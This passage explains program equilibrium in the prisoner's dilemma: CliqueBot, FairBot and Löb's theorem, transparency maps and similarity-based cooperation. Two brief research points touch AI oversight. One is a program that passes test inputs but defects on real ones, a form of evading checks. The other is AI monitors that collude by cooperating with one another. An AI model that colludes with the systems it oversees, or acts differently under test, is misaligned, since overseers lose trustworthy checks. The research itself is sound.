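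The outputs C and C are not best replies to each other as actions, even though the pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), which calls CliqueBot IsMeBot, states that programs in a program equilibrium can return outputs that are not a Nash equilibrium of the base game. This is possible because the equilibrium test for the base game holds the other player's action fixed, while the test for the program game holds the other player's program text fixed.

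The right answer would be 5 if player 1 could wait until both programs had finished and then replace their own program's C with D, because player 2's program would already have cooperated. It would also be 5 if player 1 could show one program text and run another. The program game allows neither. Tennenholtz assumes that the two outputs take effect in parallel, as in any one-shot game, so neither program can react to the other's output. *Decision Theories*, a LessWrong post that compares decision theories in an imaginary tournament of programs, has an explicit rule that no program may modify its source code at any stage.

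### Three readings of "what should the program output?"

The switched output is tempting partly because "What should the program output?" can be a question about what the program will output, about what the player would like it to output, or about the program's own reasoning, and these questions can have different answers.

Once both players have submitted their programs, the two texts determine what each program outputs, and nobody has anything left to decide. If we then say that CliqueBot should output D against DefectBot, "should" only expresses an expectation, as when a programmer says that a function should return 4 when its input is 2.

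Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, separate the base game from a higher-level game in which designers choose the programs. They study how fixed pairs of programs play against each other, whether or not the designers are in equilibrium. Their program CUPOD, short for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", searches for a proof, within a set number of characters, that the opposing program will defect against it. It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. DefectBot always defects, but no proof of that fits into 10 characters, so CUPOD with a 10-character limit cooperates with it, and the player who submitted CUPOD gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, CUPOD finds a proof and defects, and the player gets 1.

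A player needs to know what programs will output against each other before choosing one, because the payoffs of the program game depend on those outputs. Critch and colleagues argue that if designers cannot foresee the outcome of a single game between their programs, it makes little sense to model the designers as in equilibrium with one another.

**What the player would like the program to output.** This reading concerns the player's preferences, since the player collects the payoff. A player whose CliqueBot meets another CliqueBot would most like their own program to output D and the other to output C, but no program they could submit produces that pair against CliqueBot. It is therefore more useful to compare the pairs of outputs the player can achieve. Against CliqueBot, the player can get 3, 1 or 0, and getting 3 requires their program to output C. Against CooperateBot and DefectBot,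 the player does better if their program outputs D, which earns 5 instead of 3 against CooperateBot and 1 instead of 0 against DefectBot. CliqueBot produces the preferred output in all three cases.

A player cannot choose a program just by listing the best output against each possible opponent and submitting a program that follows the list, because opposing programs respond to the whole text, not to one entry on the list. Suppose the other player might submit either CliqueBot or CliqueBot with an extra space. The only way to get 3 against either version is to submit that version's exact text, so no single program can get 3 against both, even though the preferred output is C in both cases. A program that cooperates with both versions is a third text, so both defect against it and its player gets 0 each time.

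**What the program would conclude.** Some programs contain a procedure for weighing their options. One in *Decision Theories* tries to deduce the payoff that would follow from each possible output, then outputs the one with the highest payoff. We can ask whether such a program reasons correctly, though reasoning about its own output raises logical difficulties. CliqueBot doesn't reach any conclusion about what it ought to do. As Filan remarked to Oesterheld, programs like CliqueBot don't calculate expected payoffs, because the rule for when to cooperate is written into them.

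A program that went through the two premises for defection and then output D, whatever it read, would behave exactly like DefectBot and get a payoff of 1 against CliqueBot. The player can reason about which program to submit and choose one that does no reasoning. If the player expects the other side to submit CliqueBot, they should submit CliqueBot too, even though it only compares texts.

### No program dominates another

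Dominance is a sound principle when applied to programs, so a player might use it to rule some of them out. This works in the game with only three programs, where DefectBot strictly dominates CooperateBot and CliqueBot weakly dominates DefectBot. If players may submit any program, however, no program even weakly dominates another, so dominance does not rule out even CooperateBot.

To prove this, take any program p and write Only(p) for the program that cooperates if the other text is exactly p and defects otherwise. It is easy to write, because it can store p's text as data and compare the opposing text with it. Suppose the other player submits Only(p):

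- A player who submits p meets cooperation, and receives 3 if p outputs C or 5 if p outputs D.
- A player who submits any other text meets defection, and receives 1 or 0.

So p earns at least 3 against Only(p), and every other program earns at most 1. To weakly dominate p, a program must earn at least as much as p against every opponent, so no other program weakly dominates p. Since p could be any program, no program weakly dominates any other. A lottery over programs can't weakly dominate p either, because whenever it selects a program other than p, it earns at most 1 against Only(p).

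The proof assumes that p outputs an action against Only(p), as it must in Tennenholtz's language without loops. It also works if the rules count a program that never finishes as defecting. The earlier proof that CliqueBot is the only best reply to itself uses the same idea, since CliqueBot cooperates only with an exact copy of itself.

The next table shows what happens if we add Only(CooperateBot) and Only(DefectBot) to the original three programs. It gives the row player's payoffs:

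| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | Only(CooperateBot) | Only(DefectBot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **CliqueBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Only(CooperateBot)** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Only(DefectBot)** | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

CooperateBot now earns more than any other program in the fourth column, so nothing dominates it. DefectBot does the same in the fifth column and CliqueBot in the third. But CliqueBot weakly dominates both of the new programs. We could prevent this by adding an Only program for each, but those programs would themselves be dominated unless we added more. The proof therefore requires an unlimited supply of programs. On a finite list, whether one program dominates another depends on what else is on the list.

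CooperateBot is still not a sensible choice. Suppose a player thinks the other will submit Only(CooperateBot) with probability x and DefectBot otherwise. CooperateBot then earns 3x on average and DefectBot earns 1, so CooperateBot is better only if x is more than one third. There seems to be little reason to expect that, because a player who expected to meet CooperateBot would do better with DefectBot, which earns 5, than with Only(CooperateBot), which earns 3.

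As in the game with three programs, CooperateBot is never part of a program equilibrium. The best reply to it defects, which leaves the player who chose CooperateBot with 0, and that player could guarantee more by choosing DefectBot.

The case against CooperateBot therefore depends on which programs the other player is likely to submit. The case against cooperating in the base game needs no such assumption, because defecting does better against both of the other player's possible actions. A dominance argument against CooperateBot would have to hold against every possible program, including many that nobody has a reason to submit.

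### Does anyone have to see the other program first?

Each player's program can respond to the other's, so it can seem that each player must see the other's program before writing their own. Neither player would then be able to start.

Only the programs read each other, and as Oesterheld explains to Filan, they do so at run time, after both players have finished writing. Each output depends on both texts, but neither text depends on the other and neither output is an input to the other program, so the order of events is not circular. Two programs can still create a circle while running if each simulates the other, but this affects whether they halt, not who writes first.

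A player can write CliqueBot without knowing anything about the opposing program, because CliqueBot's rule covers every possible program text. To write Only(p), a player has to choose some p, but can do so without having seen the other player's program. If the other player submits any program other than p, Only(p) defects. The dominance proof does not require a correct guess either, because dominance compares programs against everything the other player could submit.

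Suppose the players agree beforehand to submit CliqueBot. If player 1 keeps the agreement, player 2 gets 3 by keeping it too and at most 1 by breaking it. But if they agree to cooperate in the base game, a player who trusts the other to keep the agreement can get 5 instead of 3 by breaking it.

The choices do become circular if players choose rules about each other's actions instead of texts, as when one player adopts "do the same as the other" and the second adopts "do the opposite". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the game theorist Nigel Howard (not the J. V. Howard of the self-recognizing program) avoided such conflicts by arranging the choices in levels.

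At the lowest level, both players choose C or D. One level up, player 2 instead chooses one of four rules: always cooperate, always defect, copy player 1's action, or do the opposite. At the next level, player 1 chooses a rule that assigns C or D to each of player 2's four rules, so player 1 has 2⁴ = 16 rules to choose from. Each rule refers only to choices at lower levels, and every combination of choices determines both players' actions.

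Cooperation first becomes an equilibrium at this third level. Player 2 chooses to copy player 1's action, and player 1 cooperates if player 2 has chosen to copy and defects otherwise. Both then cooperate and receive 3 each. If player 2 switches to another rule, player 1 defects and player 2 receives at most 1. If player 1 switches to a rule that defects against copying, player 2 copies the defection and player 1 receives 1.

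The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the question of how the players are supposed to decide which level to play at and who copies whom. The program game needs no levels because both players submit programs. Any program can take any text as input, including its own.

### The programmers' game

A commenter on *Decision Theories* raised a different objection to games between programs, calling them "ill-posed". The commenter argued that programs with access to each other's source code appear to be playing the prisoner's dilemma but are playing a fundamentally different game. In a well-posed game, according to the commenter, the way a player decides should lie outside the game, where others can observe it only indirectly.

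The commenter also offered a proof that no way of deciding is correct for these programs. For any candidate program p, there can be opponents that defect against p and cooperate with every other program, the reverse of what Only(p) does. Against these opponents, p earns at most 1 and every other program earns at least 3, so p is the worst possible choice.

The commenter then proposed turning to what they called the programmers' game, which they considered well-posed. The programmer assigns a probability to each program they might face and looks for the program with the highest average payoff against that mixture. The commenter admitted this is hard when there are infinitely many possible programs. They also noticed that choosing the probabilities leads back to a game between the programmers, with its own Nash equilibria.

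One reply accepted that access to source code makes a different game, just as repeating the prisoner's dilemma does. It added that some real situations are closer to the version with source code than to the classical one, such as a cold war in which each power has spies in the other's government. Another reply pointed out that an opponent trying to maximize their own payoff will not write a program just to punish a particular way of deciding. Opponents who would write one are possible, but a programmer is less likely to meet them.

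The commenter was right that the choice takes place in the programmers' game, which is the program game as Tennenholtz defines it and also the designers' game of Critch and colleagues. "Ill-posed" is a less accurate description of what happens between the programs. If both programs halt, their texts determine the outcome, or its probabilities if they randomize. The programs are not players, so there is no second game between them for a theory of choice to solve. Every program p has an opponent that punishes it, so no program is best against all opponents, but this does not make the players' problem ill-defined. Rock-paper-scissors is a well-defined game, and it has no action that is best against all others either.

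The reply that such opponents are unlikely has some force, but it needs an assumption about the other player that the argument for defection in the base game doesn't need. A program that cooperates with everything except p also cooperates with DefectBot, so a player who submits it risks getting 0. This is a reason not to expect it from a player who cares only about their own payoff, but it doesn't establish which program to expect instead, and each player's best program still depends on what they expect the other to submit.

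## When choosing a program amounts to choosing an action

Submitting a program differs from choosing an action only because the program's text can affect what the other program outputs. The rules of the program game guarantee three conditions that make this possible:

- Each program reads the other's text before it outputs an action.
- The text that a program reads is the text that the computer runs.
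- Nobody can change a text after the other program has read it.

If any of these conditions fails for even one player, mutual defection is again the only equilibrium outcome of the prisoner's dilemma.

### Removing the conditions one at a time

Suppose the computer gives every program a blank page instead of the other program's text. A program without randomness then has only one possible output, so submitting it has the same effect as choosing that action. CliqueBot always outputs D, just as DefectBot does, because a blank page differs from its own text. The program game's payoff table is the base game's table with rows and columns repeated, so outputting D is dominant again.

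If only one program can read the other's text, both programs still defect in equilibrium. Suppose player 2's program reads player 1's text, while player 1's program gets a blank page. Player 2 could submit a program that cooperates only with CooperateBot, which would give player 1 a reason to submit CooperateBot. But player 2's text has no effect on player 1's output, so player 2 would get 5 instead of 3 by submitting DefectBot. In equilibrium, player 2's program therefore outputs D, and player 1's best reply is also D.

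Now suppose each program reads the text the other player shows, but a player may show one text and run another. If both players show CliqueBot but player 1 runs DefectBot, player 2's program reads CliqueBot and outputs C, so player 1 receives 5 instead of 3. Whatever texts the players show, either player can run DefectBot instead, and gains at least 1 point whenever this changes their own action from C to D.

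In the standard program game, the players do not need to verify which text runs, because the same computer shows each program's text to the other and runs it. Without such a trusted third party, each player needs other evidence that the text shown is the text that runs. Reading the text closely does not provide this evidence. Two machines can run the same text differently, so a check has to cover the machine and the software that translates the text into machine instructions. Checking the parts separately may not be enough, since parts that look harmless individually can together replace the program's output.

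Even an imperfect check can keep the pair of CliqueBots an equilibrium. Suppose player 1 shows CliqueBot but runs DefectBot, and the check catches the switch with probability v before the programs run. If it does, player 2's CliqueBot reads the text of DefectBot and player 1 receives 1; otherwise player 1 receives 5. Player 1 therefore receives 5 − 4v on average, which is more than 3 only if v is below one half. With these payoffs, the check needs to catch at least half of all switched texts.

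A program's text can also be accurate when the other program reads it but out of date by the time the program runs. If, after player 2's program has read CliqueBot, player 1 can replace it with a program that defects, player 2's program still outputs C because of the old text, and player 1 again receives 5. This does not work if the replacement is written into the text itself, because CliqueBot defects against any program whose text contains an instruction to overwrite itself with DefectBot halfway through.

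### Transparency maps

In each of these cases, a player can change the action their program outputs without changing what the other program reads. Duclaux and colleagues turn this into a general condition, which also covers programs that receive some information about each other but not the full text.

In their model, a program receives a belief instead of a text. A belief is a list of probabilities, one for each program that the other player might have submitted from a finite set. A transparency map determines which belief each submitted program produces. Write τ₁(p₂) for the belief that player 1's program receives when player 2 submits p₂, and τ₂(p₁) for the belief that player 2's program receives when player 1 submits p₁. Player 1's payoff is then

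U₁(p₁, p₂) = u₁(run(p₁, τ₁(p₂)), run(p₂, τ₂(p₁))).

The rules, not the players, fix the map from the other player's program to the belief about it. Suppose the set contains CooperateBot, DefectBot and CliqueBot. Under full transparency, the belief gives probability 1 to the program that the other player submitted, and the result is the ordinary program game. If the belief gives each program probability one third whatever the other player submits, the map is constant and has the same effect as a blank page. An intermediate map might give DefectBot probability 1 when the other player submits it, but give CooperateBot and CliqueBot probability one half each when the other player submits either of them.

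Mutual defection is an equilibrium outcome under every map, because DefectBot ignores its belief just as it ignores the other program's text. Whether other equilibrium outcomes exist depends on the map.

### Undetectable deviations

A player has undetectable deviations if, for every program p they might submit, every belief μ their program might receive and every action x, the set contains a program r with two properties:

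- r produces the same belief as p for the other player's program.
- r outputs x when it receives μ.

Suppose each player submits a label, red or blue, and a rule that assigns C or D to each label the other player might have. The programs receive only each other's labels. If both players submit a red label and the rule "cooperate with red, defect against blue", both programs cooperate. But a player can keep the red label and change the rule to "always defect", which yields 5 instead of 3. Since any label can go with any rule, either player can deviate undetected. Programs that search the opposing text for particular words have the same weakness.

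Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game. The proof starts from an arbitrary program equilibrium:

1. Let (p₁, p₂) be a pure program equilibrium in which the programs output the actions a₁ and a₂.
2. Let μ be the belief that p₁ receives, and let x be a best reply to a₂ in the base game.
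3. Because player 1 has undetectable deviations, some program r outputs x on μ and produces the same belief as p₁.
4. If player 1 switches from p₁ to r, player 2's program receives the same belief as before and still outputs a₂. Player 1 then receives u₁(x, a₂).
5. In equilibrium no switch raises player 1's payoff, so u₁(a₁, a₂) is at least u₁(x, a₂). Since x is a best reply to a₂, a₁ must be one too.

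The same steps apply to player 2, so a₁ and a₂ are best replies to each other and form a Nash equilibrium of the base game. Conversely, for any Nash equilibrium of the base game, the constant programs that output its actions form a program equilibrium under any map, for the same reason that two DefectBots do.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection, even if only one player has undetectable deviations. By the five steps, that player's program outputs D in every pure equilibrium, so the other player's best reply is also to output D.

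The theorem is about equilibrium outcomes and does not require every program to amount to an action. Every program does amount to an action when the map is constant. In the game with labels, a player who switches from red to blue may change the other program's output, but the equilibrium outcomes are still those of the base game because a label does not restrict what its program does.

Some deviations can also be undetectable when a program is tested instead of read. Suppose player 2's program receives only the outputs of player 1's program on a few test inputs. Player 1 can then submit a program that produces the expected outputs on those inputs and defects on all others. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that tests can deter this only if player 1's program cannot distinguish the real game's inputs from test inputs.

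### Why full transparency rules them out

A counting argument shows that undetectable deviations require programs to share beliefs. For any program p and any belief μ, a player with undetectable deviations has a program that outputs C on μ and a program that outputs D on μ, and both produce the same belief as p. These two programs are different because they output different actions on the same input, so at least two programs produce the same belief as p. Therefore, if the player's n programs produce b different beliefs, 2b ≤ n.

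The game with labels satisfies the condition 2b ≤ n, where b is the number of beliefs and n is the number of programs. It has two labels and four rules, which give eight programs and two beliefs, and 2 × 2 is less than 8. Under full transparency, each program produces its own belief, so b equals n. The condition would then be 2n ≤ n, which is impossible.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee undetectable deviations. Suppose every program has two versions that behave identically and differ only by a space at the end. If the belief does not reveal the space, every group has at least two members, but switching between versions does not change the program's behavior.

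Ruling out undetectable deviations does not guarantee cooperation. If the only programs are CooperateBot and DefectBot, full transparency makes every deviation detectable, but neither program uses what it reads, so mutual defection is still the only equilibrium outcome.

### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues also computed outcomes for partial transparency, using a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 0 and −1 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The players choose from eight programs. Two are CooperateBot and DefectBot. Four others run the opposing program against fixed test programs and choose an action based on the results. One of these, TitForTatBot, copies what the opposing program does against CooperateBot. The remaining two search for proofs. DupocBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the opposing program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. CupodBot,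 the CUPOD of Critch and colleagues, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opposing program will defect.

Under full transparency, if players can randomize over programs, this game has many equilibria but only three outcomes: both programs always cooperate, both always defect, or, in one equilibrium, both cooperate with probability 11/18. In every equilibrium where both programs always cooperate, each player submits DupocBot with probability at least 1/9.

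Replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory, can be used to study which equilibria players might reach. Each member of a large population uses one program, and members meet in random pairs. A program's share of the population grows if its average payoff is above the population's average and shrinks if it is below. The rate of change is the program's share multiplied by the difference between the two averages.

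Suppose a share q of the population uses CliqueBot and the rest use DefectBot, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. CliqueBot receives 1 + 2q on average, DefectBot receives 1, and the population average is 1 + 2q². CliqueBot's share therefore grows at the rate q(2q − 2q²) = 2q²(1 − q), which is positive whenever both programs are present. The population moves toward CliqueBot alone, even though two DefectBots are also an equilibrium. Growth is slow while CliqueBots are few, because they rarely meet each other.

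Duclaux and colleagues started from 1,000 random mixtures of the eight programs under full transparency, and all of them reached full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every run. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived with it in 955 runs, since all three programs cooperate with one another and so earn the same.

Under partial transparency, each program works out what it would do against every program it believes it might be facing. It adds up the probabilities of the programs it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is at least a fixed caution level. If the total is 0.6, for example, the program cooperates at a caution level of 0.5 and defects at 0.7.

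The maps give the most probability to programs that resemble the one the other player submitted. Behavioral maps measure resemblance by counting the opponents against which two programs act differently, and syntactic maps by counting the edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's. The transparency level is the fraction of the initial uncertainty about the other program that the map removes on average. Eight equally likely programs amount to 3 bits of uncertainty, so a level of 0.5 leaves 1.5 bits.

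The researchers varied the transparency level in steps of 0.01. These are the lowest levels at which they found a fully cooperative equilibrium:

| Caution level | Behavioral maps | Syntactic maps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At these levels and above, every simulated population reached full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below them, nearly all populations ended in mutual defection. The exceptions were in three narrow ranges with behavioral maps, where the populations cycled among four programs without settling and mutual cooperation occurred about a fifth of the time.

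At any transparency level above zero, the eight programs produce eight different beliefs, so by the counting argument, every deviation is detectable. Full cooperation requires considerably more transparency, because a program with a fixed caution level responds to a difference between two beliefs only if it is large enough.

The exact figures depend on which programs are available. When Duclaux and colleagues added two programs that each defect only against one of the proof-searching programs, the share of populations that reached full cooperation under full transparency fell from 100% to 97.5%. The outcomes of two pairings also depend on an unsolved question about the length of proofs. If the answer is the opposite of what the researchers assumed, 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation under full transparency. In that case, cooperative equilibria can also appear at a low level of partial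 transparency, disappear, and return at a higher level. It is not known whether more transparency always preserves existing equilibrium outcomes in other games. The researchers are concerned with AI systems that oversee one another, where mutual cooperation would be collusion.

### Programs that receive only a measure of similarity

Programs can sustain cooperation even when each receives only a single number measuring how different the two programs are. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study this setting in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*. In their main example, the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each player submits a threshold, and their program cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than that threshold. The number is the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program.

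If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, the distance is 1/4. The program with the lower threshold cooperates if its noise is at most 1/4, which happens with probability 1/4. The other program cooperates with probability 1/2.

If both players submit a threshold of 1, both programs always cooperate, and this is an equilibrium. Suppose player 1 lowers their threshold by a small amount d. Player 1's program then defects with probability 2d, because its threshold is lower by d and the number it receives is higher by d. Player 2's program defects with probability d. Defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 3, so player 1 gains 2d from their own program's defection and loses 3d from player 2's, a net loss of d.

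This equilibrium depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting against a cooperator gains 2 points instead of 1. For small d, player 1 then gains about 4d and loses about 3d, so two thresholds of 1 are no longer an equilibrium. The most cooperative equilibrium has both thresholds at 2/3, so each program cooperates two thirds of the time and each player receives about 2.56 on average. The pair of CliqueBots, by contrast, is an equilibrium in every prisoner's dilemma.

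The equilibria also depend on how the rules measure similarity. If the measure always returns the same number, the equilibria are exactly those of the base game. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure, an equilibrium can produce any pair of lotteries over actions that gives each player at least their minimax value. A measure that returns only 0 or 1 is enough. In their proof, it returns 0 if both players submit the intended programs and 1 otherwise, so the rules of the game make a comparison much like CliqueBot's.

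Players who learn by trial and error may not find these equilibria. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex version of the game, improving each in turn against the other. The 26 runs that started from random networks generally ended in mutual defection. As long as one network does not respond to similarity in the right way, the other's best reply is to defect.

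Another 28 runs began by training each network to do well against copies of itself and against random networks, which taught it to cooperate when the measured difference was small. Of these runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff was about −2.77, compared with −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection.

In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) also study learning, but they assume full access to the other program and vary how strongly each program responds to it. Each player chooses a number, θ₁ or θ₂. Player 1's program cooperates with probability σ(θ₁ + γθ₂), and Player 2's with probability σ(θ₂ + γθ₁), where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and γ is the strength of the response. If γ is zero, each player's number affects only their own program's action.

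Suppose both programs start with a one-half chance of cooperating, and each player adjusts their number in whichever direction raises their own payoff. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Todorov and colleagues' general formula implies that the players first move toward cooperation if γ is above 3/7 and toward defection if it is below. At the starting point, a player loses 0.015 points if their own program's chance of cooperating rises by one percentage point, and gains 0.035 points if the other program's chance rises by the same amount. Cooperating more therefore raises a player's payoff if the other program's chance of cooperating rises by more than 3/7 as much. This result concerns only the initial direction of learning, and the players may not end in an equilibrium. It also bears only indirectly on partial reading, because the rules fix how strongly the programs respond, whereas players in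 the program game decide this by choosing a program.

### Whether this is still the prisoner's dilemma

One objection is that this is no longer the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners in separate cells cannot read each other's reasoning, and even if they could, they have no trusted third party to guarantee that the other will act on it. Without that guarantee, a player can show a program that cooperates and run one that defects, so seeing the program gives the other player no reason to cooperate.

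The objection is correct that this is a different game, because program equilibrium changes the rules of the dilemma. It does not solve the original dilemma, where D still strictly dominates C. CliqueBot's existence gives a player who must choose between C and D no reason to choose C.

The third party in the program game is a computer that runs whatever programs the players submit, and it does not enforce cooperation. It doesn't change the payoffs, as a court would by fining defectors, or remove the option to defect, as a binding contract could. Two players who submit DefectBot still receive 1 each. Cooperation becomes stable only if the players submit programs that respond to each other's texts in the right way.

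Which of the two games better describes a given situation is a separate question. Many real situations probably lie between them, which is a reason to study transparency maps and measures of similarity.

*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) keeps the rules of the base game but changes the definition of equilibrium. It drops Nash's assumption that one player's choice stays fixed while the other's changes. The players predict each other correctly in every possible case, so if one had defected, the other would have anticipated it and defected too. On this definition, both players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. The program game changes the rules but keeps Nash's assumption, applying it to the submitted programs. A reader who rejects Fourny's assumption about prediction and thinks that prisoners in separate cells should defect can therefore still accept that two CliqueBots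 are an equilibrium.

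## Programs that respond to what the other program does

Even an extra space in one of two CliqueBots makes them defect against each other, so each player receives 1 instead of 3. Either player could get 3 by submitting the other's version, so this pair is not an equilibrium. But the players cannot read each other's programs before submitting their own, so they have to agree on the exact text beforehand. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld says this is difficult when people write their programs independently and at different times, especially if the programs do more than play a prisoner's dilemma.

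A player could give CliqueBot a list of other program texts to cooperate with. Barasz and colleagues object that this leaves all the reasoning to the player, who must work out in advance which programs would cooperate in return. CliqueBot would still defect against any program missing from the list, however cooperative that program is.

The definition of program equilibrium does not distinguish fragile equilibria from robust ones. Oesterheld recalls a game theorist who found it strange that the literature had no formal definition of robustness. Intuitively, cooperation is robust if harmless changes to a program, such as an extra space, do not end it. Cooperation is more robust when a program's output depends on what the other program does rather than on the other program's exact text. A program can find out what the other will do by proving it or by running the other program.

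### FairBot and the apparent circle

FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It outputs C if it finds one and D otherwise. Barasz and colleagues published this program and credit its main result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Every program text has a numerical code, so a statement about a program's output can be translated into a statement about numbers.

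FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, because it is easy to prove that CooperateBot always outputs C. It defects against DefectBot, because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Its behavior against a copy of itself is harder to work out. FairBot cooperates only if it first proves that the copy cooperates, and since the two programs are identical, this means proving that FairBot itself cooperates.

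Both answers seem to fit this description, although only one can be correct because FairBot's text is definite. If the two programs cooperate, there could be a proof that they do. If they defect, it is because there is no such proof. Van der Hoek and colleagues found the same two coherent outcomes for two programs that each cooperate exactly when the other does.

When the version of FairBot with a limit on proof length plays a copy of itself, there is a finite proof that the copy cooperates, so both programs cooperate. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what would happen. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% predicted that the search would fail and the programs would defect. The usual mistaken reasoning is that FairBot would have to prove that its copy proves that FairBot proves something, and so on without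 end, which no finite proof could do.

### Löb's theorem

The proof relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write ⊢ P if Peano Arithmetic proves the statement P, and write □P for the statement that P has a proof. The theorem is:

If ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.

In words, if we can prove that P would be true if it had a proof, then P does have a proof.

The statement □P → P is not always provable, even though whatever has a proof should be true. If P is the false statement 0 = 1, then □P → P means that 0 = 1 has no proof, and therefore that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The condition in Löb's theorem is therefore demanding, but FairBot meets it because of how its text is written.

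Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

1. FairBot's instructions are to cooperate with a program if there is a proof that this program cooperates with it. When the other program is also FairBot, this means that if P has a proof, then P is true. Anyone can verify this by reading the text, so ⊢ □P → P.
2. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ P.
3. FairBot's search therefore finds a proof of P, and both programs output C.

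Two versions of FairBot can cooperate with each other even if their texts differ. Let A be the statement that the first version cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The first cooperates if B has a proof, and the second cooperates if A has a proof. If "A and B" has a proof, then A and B each have a proof, so both programs cooperate and "A and B" is true. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" therefore has a proof.

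An extra space does not affect this argument. Barasz and colleagues note that two versions can even be written in different programming languages, or search for proofs from different axioms, as long as the axioms have enough in common for the argument to work.

The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Logicians can construct such a sentence with much the same technique that lets a program reproduce its own text. Critch and colleagues outline the proof for two cooperating programs. The general version has the same structure and starts from the assumption that ⊢ □P → P.

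1. Construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof, then P is true".
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Then "if Ψ has a proof, then P is true" has one too. The system can also check the proof of Ψ and so prove that Ψ has a proof. Together these give a proof of P. Therefore ⊢ □Ψ → □P.
3. By assumption, ⊢ □P → P, so ⊢ □Ψ → P.
4. The statement □Ψ → P is equivalent to Ψ, so step 3 has also proved Ψ.
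5. Since Ψ has a proof, ⊢ □Ψ. By step 3, ⊢ P.

### Why FairBot cannot be exploited

FairBot outputs C only after it finds a proof in Peano Arithmetic that the other program cooperates with it. If everything that Peano Arithmetic proves is true, no program can output D while FairBot outputs C, so a player who submits FairBot never receives 0.

The pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium for the same reason. A player whose opponent has submitted FairBot cannot receive 5, which leaves 3, 1 and 0. Submitting FairBot yields 3, so no other program does better. But some do equally well. CooperateBot also gets 3 against FairBot, whereas CliqueBot is the only best reply to itself. (FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot in return, although a program that defected would earn 5.)

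FairBot outputs C only after it has found a proof that the other program will cooperate. Switching the output to D at that point would not earn the player 5 against another FairBot, because the player would have to submit a different text, one that defects once the proof is found. The other FairBot would then search for a proof that this text cooperates. No such proof exists, because the text defects whether or not its own search succeeds. Both programs would therefore output D, and the player would receive 1.

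A player who submits FairBot might say "I cooperate if you do", which describes the program's text. The player makes no further choice when the computer runs the program. FairBot uses a proof that the other program cooperates to determine its output, and the player cannot see that proof and reconsider.

Critch and colleagues describe a similar arrangement between two institutions. Each adopts rules and a culture that lead it to cooperate once it concludes that the other will. The institutions inspect each other and sign a document predicting that both will cooperate, which is not a contract and carries no penalty for defecting. The prediction comes true because each institution has already adopted the right policy, so most of the effort goes into changing the policies before anyone signs. Unlike the program texts in the program game, a real institution's policies can change after they are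 inspected.

### Limits on proof length

FairBot as described so far could search forever if no proof exists. DupocBot avoids this by checking only proofs of up to k characters. There are finitely many such texts, so the search always ends. If it finds no proof, DupocBot defects.

Löb's theorem does not apply directly to limited searches, but Critch proved a version that does. The notation □ₖP means that P has a proof of at most k characters. If P(k) is a statement that mentions k, and we can prove that □ₖP(k) → P(k) holds for every k above some number, then P(k) has a proof of at most k characters whenever k is large enough. When P(k) says that DupocBot with limit k cooperates with a copy of itself, we can prove the implication from DupocBot's instructions. Two DupocBots with a large enough limit therefore cooperate. Oesterheld adds in the interview with Filan that the two programs can have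 different limits if both limits are large enough.

With a limit of 10 characters, DupocBot finds no useful proofs and behaves like DefectBot, even against a copy of itself. With a longer limit, it still cooperates only with programs whose cooperation is easy enough to prove. If a program would cooperate with it but has code so tangled that every proof of this exceeds the limit, DupocBot defects. Critch and colleagues see an advantage in this, because it rewards players for writing programs that others can understand. But DupocBot can also treat two programs differently when they behave identically.

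The search can also take impractically long, because the simplest method checks every possible text in alphabetical order and the number of texts grows exponentially with k. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds for any search order. If both programs check the right proof first, they cooperate almost immediately. This works for programs whose authors anticipated each other's designs, but it helps less against unfamiliar ones. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove what some programs, such as large neural networks, will output.

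The method can also work when the other program's output is uncertain. Critch and colleagues describe a version that cooperates with probability q if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates with probability at least q, and otherwise defects. If q is at least one half and the limit is large enough, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random draws are independent. For q = 0.9, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.81.

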